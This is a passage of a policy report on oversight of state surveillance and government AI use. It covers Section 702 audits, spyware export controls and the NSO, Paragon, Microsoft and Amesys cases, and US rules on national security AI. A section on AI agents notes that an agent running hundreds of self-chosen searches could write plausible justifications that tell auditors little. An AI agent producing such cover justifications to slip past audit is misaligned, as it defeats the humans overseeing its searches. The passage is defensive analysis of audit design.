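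The court's idea of "end-to-end safeguards" is more useful for other technologies. The court divided interception into four stages: collecting the messages, applying selectors, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing them. The intrusion grows as the process moves towards an individual, so the state must assess at each stage whether the step is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. An independent authority must then supervise it using detailed records that the agencies keep at every stage, and the operation must be open to review afterwards.

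The court also said that national law must define, among other things, the grounds for interception, the procedures for authorising it and for examining the material, the precautions for sharing the material, and the limits on how long the state may keep it. The law must give the supervisors and later reviewers power to deal with breaches. An agency also needs independent approval before it uses selectors that it knows are connected to journalists.

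These requirements bind the members of the Council of Europe, not the United States. The American system satisfies some of them, since judges approve its procedures every year and it keeps detailed records of searches. It is weaker on independent approval of searches for particular people, because the FBI's own attorneys approve those searches. The warrant dispute in Congress is roughly about this weakness, except that the American proposals would protect only Americans.

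### Where inspections run out

Much of this oversight depends on agencies noticing and reporting their own mistakes. The US Government Accountability Office, GAO (2026), describes this in another part of the FBI's work, "assessments", which are enquiries that fall short of a full investigation. The FBI relies on staff to report when they break the rules on assessments, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts violations. The FBI had not examined whether other tools could find more. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years. The Section 702 regime is unusually thorough by comparison, because it audits every search about an American.

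An agency can also misreport its activity by mistake. In 2022 the NSA discovered that it had miscounted its approved search terms for five years. Its count for 2018 was 4,185 too low, and correcting it raised that year's published total, which also covers other agencies, from 9,707 to 13,892. Some of the errors came from the way the NSA classified terms and trained new staff. The Justice Department checked the approvals left out of the count and found that they met the standard, so the mistake hid no abuse. However, nobody outside the agency had spotted the mistake from the published figures.

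Overseers and agencies may also disagree about what counts as a violation. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, summarised an inspector general's report on disputes between the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department officials who oversee them. They disagreed about the standard for a permissible search, and poor communication between them substantially delayed reports to the court. Even a complete log of a search may not settle whether it was permissible. An AI exemption for "foreign intelligence analysis" would probably cause the same kind of dispute unless someone defined the term before the work began.

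There is a larger gap in the oversight of spying abroad, much of which US agencies conduct under Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981. The NSA generally does not need the court's approval to collect foreigners' communications overseas when it does so without going through American companies. The agencies have internal rules, and inspectors general and congressional committees oversee them, but no judge reviews their procedures each year, and the public gets no equivalent of the FBI's search count.

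The lapse of Section 702 could move more work into this gap. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies find other ways to collect on the same targets. They suggested drafting an executive order to authorise the surveillance "if necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service. Strict control of one legal route can therefore push an agency towards a looser one. The same could happen with AI if an agency could choose between a closely audited model and an unaudited one.

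The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency with five seats, has been one of the few independent bodies able to look at both routes, at least in counter-terrorism. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Two of the removed members sued and won in a district court that May, but an appeals court then suspended the ruling. The board still published a review in September 2025 of the safeguards that President Biden had ordered for signals intelligence in 2022, and found that the agencies had updated their policies to comply. The review covered policies, procedures and training rather than what analysts actually did.

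An oversight body whose members the president can remove in a week gives weak protection against a president who wants to avoid scrutiny. The court gives stronger protection in this respect because its members are federal judges with life tenure.

### From a search to a prompt

An agency that runs a language model over Section 702 data should still have to follow the Section 702 rules. For most other government uses of AI, no outside court approves the procedures and no law requires anyone to audit every prompt. Some of the Section 702 controls could be applied to these uses fairly easily. An outside body could approve an agency's procedures once a year after reviewing its record. Software could block access to sensitive data or less restricted models until the user opts in. Agencies could require staff to write a reason before they start, and could revoke their access after a violation.

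The log itself is harder to adapt. Database searches are small and uniform. In each one, someone enters a term such as a phone number at a certain time, for a stated reason, and receives whatever messages match. An auditor can count the terms and compare each one with the stated reason. Even so, the FBI's counts need several pages of explanation.

Prompts have no standard size. A user might ask for the translation of a sentence, then attach a year of somebody's messages and ask what the person is hiding. Each request counts as one prompt. To judge the second, an auditor would need the prompt, the attached files, the answer and the version of the model, since another version might have answered differently. The auditor would therefore read far more private material than a list of search terms contains, and would need security clearance to do so.

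Rules that depend on identifiers can also fail to cover prompts. The controls on FBI searches start to apply when someone enters a term associated with an American. If an analyst asks a model to read a foreign suspect's correspondence and describe everyone who seems sympathetic to him, the answer may profile several Americans even though the analyst never typed a name. The rules for databases do not clearly settle whether that counts as a search about an American. If it does not, the yearly total of such searches could stay low while the intrusion grew.

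Reviewing every search also becomes impractical as volume grows. Government lawyers can review 7,413 search terms a year one by one, but they could hardly have done so with the three million used in 2021. An agency whose staff use a chatbot all day may well produce that many prompts. Auditors would then have to sample the prompts or use software to select which ones to read, and either method can miss a rare abuse.

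### Long agent tasks

An AI agent makes the comparison even harder because it chooses many of its own steps. Suppose an official asks an agent to find out who paid for a foreign hacking campaign. The agent searches for a bank account, finds four names in the results, searches for those, and continues for several hours. Two of the names turn out to be American. The agent may have run five hundred searches based on one instruction and one reason from the official.

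The FBI's closest equivalent to a search task run by an AI agent is the batch job, in which many searches share a single justification. Batch jobs produced both the largest innocent spike in the figures and the search on 19,000 donors, and the FBI now requires an attorney to approve every batch of any size. An attorney can read a batch's search terms before approving it, but an AI agent's list of terms isn't complete until the agent has finished, so anyone who approves its task is approving searches without knowing what they will be.

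The agent could instead stop and ask a person whenever it is about to search for an American. This would preserve the existing rule but slow the agent somewhat, and it works only if the agent can tell who is American. A looser arrangement would let the agent search foreign identifiers without asking and block all other searches unless an official had opted in. Both depend on controls in the database, which an agency can enforce whatever the model has learned to do.

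The written reason for a search is the hardest requirement to apply to AI agents. Section 702 procedures require whoever conducts a search to have a proper purpose and a specific factual basis for it. If an AI agent picks the search term, the official may have neither. The agent could write a plausible justification for each of its five hundred searches, but an auditor would learn little from them about what any official knew or intended. It would be better to make a named official answer for the whole task, record every search and every file the agent opened, and have the auditor judge whether the later steps still served the original purpose.

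## What surveillance exports show about controls on state customers

American judges and inspectors have legal power over the agencies that run Section 702, but a company that sells surveillance technology abroad has only a contract with its customers and sometimes an export licence from its own government. Courts, parliaments and the companies have documented how these controls worked when state customers misused a product or were accused of it.

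### The controls, from licence to termination

The first control is the export licence, through which the seller's government can block a sale or attach conditions to it. Many governments base their lists of controlled goods on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the lists. One was equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to extract data or take control. The other was equipment that monitors internet traffic on the scale of a national network, searches it for particular people and maps their contacts.

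Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, decides for itself which sales to license. The United States did not apply the controls on intrusion software until 2022. Israel, a leading exporter of spyware, is not a member but follows the arrangement's control list.

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 requires exporters to get a licence for everything on the EU's own list, which includes the 2013 additions. Article 5 goes further and requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the national authority tells the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks show that a buyer intends such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The duty to notify applies only if the exporter is "aware" of the intended use, so a company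 that does little checking will rarely have anything to report. The regulation covers exports from the Union, not a company's sales to its own government.

Another control is the buyer's promise about how it will use the system. Since December 2021, Israel has required foreign buyers of cyber and intelligence systems to certify that they will use them only against terrorism and serious crime. The promise gives both governments a standard to refer to, but they handle a breach through diplomacy, and the seller's government may care more about the relationship than about enforcing the promise.

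Many sellers also run their own human-rights checks. Paragon Solutions, an Israeli spyware company, told Italian legislators that it sells only to public bodies in states that can guarantee respect for human rights and civil liberties. Such checks can keep out the worst customers, but a country's record is a poor guide to what one of its agencies will do in a particular case.

Technical limits do not depend on the buyer's good faith. A spyware company can block its product from attacking phone numbers in certain countries or leave out the function that turns on a microphone. These limits resemble a language model's trained refusals. Technical limits work much better for rules that a machine can apply, such as a ban on a country code, than for a ban on targeting journalists, because a phone number does not reveal its owner's job.

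The last control, termination, is a serious threat to spyware customers because spyware depends on flaws that phone and app makers keep fixing, and it soon stops working without updates. The threat is weak when customers can run the equipment on their own.

### NSO Group and Pegasus

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can copy the contents of a phone. Some versions infect the phone without the owner doing anything. Israel's defence ministry must license each export. NSO says it sells only to government agencies that fight terrorism and serious crime.

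NSO's customers operate its Pegasus spyware and hold the records of its use. In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO said it could not see whom customers targeted, but could require them to hand over system logs when it investigated an allegation. It said it had cut off five customers since 2016, though filings unsealed in a later American lawsuit put the number at ten. NSO's audits had some effect, but the company did not publish them or name the customers. An audit that starts with an allegation also depends on someone else noticing the abuse.

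A case in the English High Court provides an example of one of these inquiries. In August 2020 NSO learned that a customer might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers during a dispute over the couple's children. Cherie Blair, an adviser to NSO, telephoned one of the lawyers to warn her. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that looks for spyware, had detected the attack independently and passed on a warning at about the same time. NSO later told the court that it had ended the customer's contract. In 2021 the court found that agents of the ruler had hacked the phones.

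In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which means exporting American technology to the company requires a licence. The department said governments had used NSO's spyware to target journalists, activists, officials and embassy workers. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The listing penalises NSO but doesn't give anyone access to its customers' logs.

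WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, got further by suing. In 2019, its engineers discovered an attack that used its servers to reach about 1,400 users. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) recounts that the district court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024 and a jury awarded damages in 2025. The lawsuit also produced evidence that NSO had not volunteered. EPIC notes that WhatsApp questioned NSO's witnesses under oath before the trial, and some then testified in California. But NSO refused to hand over some material the court had ordered it to produce, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton sanctioned it, EPIC reported.

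In October 2025 Judge Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The injunction is probably the heavier penalty for a company that sells to governments. NSO had told her in a filing, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that such an order could "force NSO out of business". She declined to suspend the order during NSO's appeal. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190.

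Enforcing it has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the evidence came from one Meta investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical and behavioural patterns. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he found them, because spyware companies could use the details to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in withholding them and had not proved its case. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern about exposing the methods is reasonable, but a judge can hardly punish a company on evidence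 it cannot test. A confidential hearing with a technical expert might satisfy both sides.

WhatsApp has had more success against NSO in American courts than the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* reports that on 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The institute represents the journalists and plans to appeal. WhatsApp could sue over the misuse of its own servers, and the court did not have to decide whether any government had broken its promises to NSO or Israel.

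### Paragon and Italy

The Italian case is better documented, because COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies, examined Paragon's Graphite spyware where the agencies used it. It published its report, *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione*, in 2025. Italy's domestic intelligence agency, AISI, and its foreign intelligence agency, AISE, had both bought Graphite under contracts that prohibited using it against journalists or human rights activists.

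On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that spyware might have infected their phones. Seven of the accounts were Italian, including those of Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work with a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

Graphite stores a database of material taken from targets' phones and an audit register of every operation and login, including maintenance by Paragon's staff. Both are on servers at the customer's premises. The customer can delete entries from the database but not from the register. Paragon told the committee that it could not see the data or learn whom its customers targeted. Paragon would therefore have needed the agencies' cooperation to conduct an audit.

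On 7 May 2025 committee members visited both agencies, searched the database and the audit register for Cancellato's number, and found nothing. They also checked for requests to intercept his communications, both in the files of the prosecutor general in Rome, who approves live interceptions, and in those of the department that coordinates the agencies. The committee concluded that Italian intelligence had not used Graphite against him. It added that Paragon has customers in many countries and does not stop them from targeting Italian numbers.

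The agencies had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia. COPASIR found this lawful and accepted that it complied with the contract, because the agencies had targeted the two men over suspected links to irregular immigration, not as human rights activists. On that reading, the ban protects activists only from an agency that gives their activism as its reason for targeting them. A developer that banned the use of its model against journalists would face the same problem whenever an agency described a journalist as a suspect in a leak.

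COPASIR also writes that the operation involving the two men ended in May 2024, but that the government authorised the use of Graphite for it on 5 September 2024. The report does not explain the discrepancy.

In March 2026 prosecutors in Rome and Naples announced that experts had found traces of spyware on the phones of all three men, dating from the early hours of 14 December 2024. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) quotes its researcher John Scott-Railton asking why earlier official investigations had not confirmed the attack on Cancellato. The prosecutors had also inspected AISI's Graphite server, which held evidence of operations against Casarini and Caccia but, as COPASIR had found, none against Cancellato.

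These findings are compatible if another Paragon customer attacked Cancellato, or if someone kept the attack out of the records. The prosecutors' experts thought the timing suggested a single campaign, which counts slightly against the first explanation. Investigators can establish from a phone that an attack took place, and from an agency's logs whether that agency was responsible. Nobody has published a check of Paragon's other customers, and Paragon says it cannot see whom they target.

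### How the Italian contracts ended

Paragon and the Italian government disagree about who ended the relationship and why. On 6 February 2025 Haaretz and The Guardian reported that Paragon had cut Italy off. Six days later the government told parliament that no contract with the intelligence services had ended. The police forces told COPASIR they had never used Paragon's software, and Paragon said its only Italian customers were the two intelligence agencies. SecurityWeek's suggestion that Paragon might have cancelled a second contract, perhaps with a police force, therefore now looks unlikely.

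COPASIR describes a joint decision on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets, followed by a decision to end the contract. *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*, in Il Sole 24 Ore, cites intelligence sources who said that both sides signed a document on 12 April ending the relationship without further claims, and that Paragon never terminated it unilaterally. In June, Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had cancelled the contracts when Italy declined. Later that month, in a statement published by LaPresse (2025), it said the contracts ended because of "suspected misuse that exceeded the usage conditions".

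The accounts may differ mainly in emphasis, since a supplier can decide to leave and then sign an agreed settlement. The April document would show how the contract formally ended, but perhaps not why. Both sides agree that Paragon proposed a check and that Italy refused it. The Record pointed out that COPASIR's report omitted the offer.

The intelligence sources defended the refusal, calling the proposed check of the logs "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method". They said that letting a private foreign company do it would have exposed confidential data and damaged the agencies' reputation with their partners. This is a fair objection to Paragon as the auditor, but it does not apply to COPASIR, the Italian committee that queried the same records. However, COPASIR lacked the powers of a parliamentary inquiry and searched only for people whose names were already public.

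The committee did less on later cases. COPASIR's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) covers further allegations involving other journalists and well-known figures in Italian finance. The committee requested information, and the government replied that the services had acted lawfully. The report mentions no further search of the logs.

A foreign spyware supplier can put evidence beyond the reach of courts in the country where the victims live. Paragon had offered to cooperate with investigations, but *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that the company had still not answered requests for help that Italian magistrates sent to Israel. TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says* notes that Spain's High Court closed an investigation into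 the use of Pegasus against Spanish politicians, saying that Israel had not cooperated.

COPASIR noted that the agencies needed only the government's permission to copy messages already stored on a phone, and asked parliament to consider requiring the prosecutor general's approval. It also recommended that an official body check whether a suspected attack is a lawful operation before a messaging company warns its users. The committee was rightly concerned that a warning can ruin a legitimate investigation. But WhatsApp's warnings brought this case to light, and a government with the power to delay them could also delay the discovery of its own abuses.

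### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit is closer to a government's use of AI, because it concerned cloud storage and AI services that Microsoft ran itself. In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review, conducted internally and by an outside firm, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on government clouds run by other suppliers.

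On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

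According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening the ministry's files. These records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but not whose calls the files contained. Smith wrote that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

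Much of this business evidence must have existed in May. The August article probably helped investigators by identifying the unit, data centre and kind of data to look for. The first review may also have been weaker because information did not reach headquarters. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites people familiar with a later inquiry, who said it examined whether local staff had fully informed the company's leaders about the unit's use of Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of the Israeli subsidiary had left after the investigation.

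The project probably continued after Microsoft's withdrawal. According to the Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft took seven weeks to act, which is quick for a legal investigation but too slow to stop a customer that needs only days to copy its files elsewhere.

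In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The clearance review could be important because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what that government is doing. The Decoder objects that the investigation never examined the military data itself and that the summary omits the departures at Microsoft Israel. In May 2026, EFF and other rights groups had asked Microsoft to publish the findings.

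Microsoft also disclosed something close to a government exemption. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave Israel special access to its technology, beyond its commercial agreements, to help rescue hostages. It limited how long the support lasted and which services it covered, and refused some requests. These limits are sensible for an emergency, but Microsoft has not published which requests it approved, so outsiders cannot judge how well it applied them.

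### Amesys, Nexa and the French courts

In 2007 the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system called Eagle, which could monitor internet traffic across the country. The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls did not cover such equipment until 2013. Libyan security officials ran the system and kept its records, which no outsider could inspect while Gaddafi held power.

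After Muammar Gaddafi fell from power in August 2011, Wall Street Journal reporters entered an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli and found Amesys manuals alongside intercepted messages. Two human rights organisations, FIDH and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint in France that October. Libyans later told French judges that security officers had detained and tortured them, and several said that interrogators had confronted them with their own messages. Amesys said that it had broken no law and had signed the contract when Western governments were repairing relations with Libya.

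Nexa Technologies, which took over the Eagle business, sold a successor system to Egypt in 2014. The EU did not bring the 2013 Wassenaar additions into its own law until the end of 2014. French journalists revealed the sale in 2017, and the same organisations filed a second complaint.

In June 2021, investigating judges charged a former head of Amesys with complicity in torture in Libya, and three Nexa managers with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt. In December 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal annulled the charges against Nexa and its managers, who became "assisted witnesses", a status between witness and accused. More than eleven years after the first complaint, no court had tried anyone.

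Criminal law can do more than a contract, because judges can seize a seller's documents and hold its managers responsible for helping a customer commit a crime. But complicity is hard to prove, because prosecutors must show that the seller knowingly assisted and connect the surveillance to the torture of particular people. The customer's logs would be the best evidence of this connection, and in Egypt the state accused of the abuse still controls them.

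### Whether outsiders found more than audits did

| Case | Who held the logs | Who could inspect them | What exposed the alleged abuse | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO | The government customers | NSO, if the customer complied with its contract | WhatsApp, forensic laboratories and journalists; NSO's own inquiries in some cases | Ten customers cut off, a US trade listing, damages and an injunction |
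| Paragon in Italy | The two intelligence agencies | A parliamentary committee and prosecutors; Italy refused Paragon's check | WhatsApp's warnings to users | The contracts ended; nobody has identified who attacked Cancellato |
| Microsoft in Israel | Microsoft held business records; the military controlled the content | Microsoft and its lawyers, who examined only the business records | The Guardian and its sources | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit reportedly moved its data |
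| Amesys and Nexa | Libyan and Egyptian security services | No outsider, until Gaddafi's government fell | Journalists, then victims' testimony | Criminal charges in 2021, some annulled in 2022 |

Outsiders, rather than routine contractual audits, brought all of these cases to public attention. Microsoft's first review cleared a customer whose services the company later cut off. The outsiders had evidence that the seller lacked or had chosen not to look at, such as traces on a phone, attacks on a messaging service or a report from someone who knew about the project.

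This does not prove that audits usually catch less. All four cases are well known because someone exposed them. When a seller finds a breach and quietly ends the contract, the public seldom hears about it, and people would know little about NSO's ten terminations without the WhatsApp lawsuit. Nobody outside the companies knows how many abuses audits prevented, or how many both auditors and outsiders missed. A fair comparison would require auditing the logs of a random sample of customers and examining the phones of their likely targets, which no spy agency is likely to permit.

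The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a seller's audit is unreliable as the only check on a state customer. The customer holds the logs and can refuse to show them, and the seller loses revenue if it finds a breach. Sellers have usually acted after an outside allegation.

Outside investigators also make mistakes, or at least disagree. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Graphite had infected the phone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, but the prosecutors' experts found no trace of spyware on it. Outsiders also detect only some cases. WhatsApp can notice only attacks that pass through its own service, and the Libyan files became available only because the government collapsed.

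### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison with surveillance exports works best when a developer gives a foreign government special access to its model, as OpenAI has done with several allies. The developer's own state can then require a licence or a promise about end use, and it is somewhat independent of the customer. But many exemptions go to the developer's own government. Export law does not apply to these because nothing is exported, and the state that would normally police the sale is also the buyer.

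A developer also has less freedom to drop its own government as a customer than a spyware company has to drop a foreign one. Paragon could lose Italy as a customer and still sell to many other countries. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the Pentagon tried to bar it from other companies' military work too. NSO's foreign customers could stop buying from it but had no authority over it, whereas an American developer is subject to American law whatever its contract says.

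The domestic case should be easier to investigate in one respect. Italian magistrates had to ask Israel for help, but a US court or congressional committee can summon both an American developer and the agency that uses its model. It might not do so, however, especially if the government invokes secrecy.

The larger difference between spyware and language models is in the evidence they leave. Spyware has to reach its target's phone, where it may leave traces that a laboratory can find. An agency can ask a language model to summarise a year of someone's messages, or to rank a list of suspects, without doing anything to their phones, so WhatsApp and Citizen Lab would have nothing to detect. The person affected may notice only the result, such as an arrest or a refused visa, and would have no way to tell that a model had contributed.

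The remaining evidence would be the prompts, answers and files on the agency's own systems, and the memories of the people who worked there. Microsoft learned something from storage totals and service records because it ran the cloud and charged for it. Anthropic would not have even that limited view, because it cannot see how the military uses its models on classified networks. If a source with a security clearance risked prosecution by speaking to a journalist, a developer that receives a flat fee and no usage figures would have little to compare with the journalist's report.

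## What laws and bills require of government AI users

When an agency runs a model on its own classified network, most evidence of misuse stays inside the agency unless a law requires officials to preserve and disclose it. U.S. presidents have written most of the rules on AI in national security, and their successors can withdraw them without Congress's approval. Congress has enacted a few binding requirements, mainly for reporting, and was still negotiating others in early December 2026.

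### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

A framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, set rules for how national security agencies could use AI. It barred them from using AI to, for example, track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or replace humans in steps critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. Before a "high-impact" use, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system.

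The framework required agencies to list their high-impact uses every year for the president's national security adviser, and it let an agency's chief AI officer waive the precautions. It gave Congress no role in approving uses or waivers, and gave outsiders no right to sue over a breach.

President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework is the obvious example of such guidance, so the list of barred uses has almost certainly lapsed. Some of the listed conduct is still illegal because the First Amendment protects speech regardless of presidential policy. Other uses, such as guessing someone's religion from a face, may no longer have a specific rule against them.

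NSPM-11's shorter list bars national security agencies from using AI to suppress free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The limit on surveillance mostly repeats existing law, so it gives an auditor little to check beyond legality. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance, but the memorandum does not require them to report to Congress and creates no right enforceable in court.

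The clearest penalty in NSPM-11 falls on suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can keep such a company for up to a year, but must tell two presidential advisers in writing within 30 days. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it keeps full discretion over its safeguards on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon may have approved those safeguards, but they would then depend on its continued approval as well as on OpenAI's discretion.

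Observers disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. He points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, that both Biden and Trump made the human chain of command responsible for AI, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the new memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

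Horowitz is right about the chain of command, and neither president let an outside body help decide how agencies use AI. But the old list of barred uses gave an inspector general something specific to check. NSPM-11 itself has no real equivalent, though later guidance could add one. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. It also called for a classified annex by the same date, and the public will not be able to read any limits in the annex.

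### The exclusion in the civilian rules

Other federal uses of AI fall under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. Civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. They must test high-impact systems before deploying them, monitor them afterwards, and stop any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must report the waiver to OMB.

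M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, which federal law defines to include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as well as systems that must stay classified. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the agency, so a Pentagon chatbot that drafts travel claims could fall under the civilian rules, while the same model on a classified network would not. Even so, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish a list of their individual uses, so the public cannot look up how the NSA uses a language model as it can for a health agency.

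NSPM-11 directs officials to make the new national security policy consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If officials take this seriously, intelligence agencies could at least have to keep inventories and assess risks. Even a classified inventory would be useful to a congressional committee if the committee could obtain it.

### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

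The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional analyst's example in which someone assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates on its own. But a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive requires less.

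Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before operational use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

The directive is executive policy, but Congress has added binding reporting duties in successive defence acts. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. Until the end of 2029, it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the fiscal 2026 act, it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon can extend a waiver without notifying the committees again.

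These duties depend on the committees' willingness to enforce them, and Congress did not press Hegseth over his incomplete notices about Anthropic. The Pentagon is also "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

A larger problem for language models is that the directive covers only weapons. A model that ranks targets for an officer to consider is usually not a weapon, although its ranking may largely determine whom the officer attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software involved in an attack as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

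NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, which could settle some of this, and to review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision schedule before. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and the 2023 text applies until the Pentagon issues a new one. The wording also matters for OpenAI because its contract ties its limit on autonomous weapons to rules like this one.

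### What Congress has already enacted

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also lists broader duties on AI in the fiscal 2026 defence act. Section 1533, the closest of these to an audit, requires a team of Pentagon officials to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The assessments cover performance, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching certain milestones.

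Congress left the Pentagon to decide which results are good enough. It also defined a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excluded systems still in research or testing. A government version that 200 intelligence analysts use could fall below the threshold, even if it had the fewest restrictions of any model in the department. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

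Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI, including guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse". The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law provides no dedicated staff or budget. As of the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by its April deadline.

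Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors, covering risks such as insider threats and tampering, and to add them to its procurement rules. A contractor that broke those rules could face the usual consequences for breaching a contract. The provisions for Pentagon officials are weaker, because Congress set deadlines but no automatic penalty for missing them.

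### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House and Senate have written different versions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so neither version was law yet.

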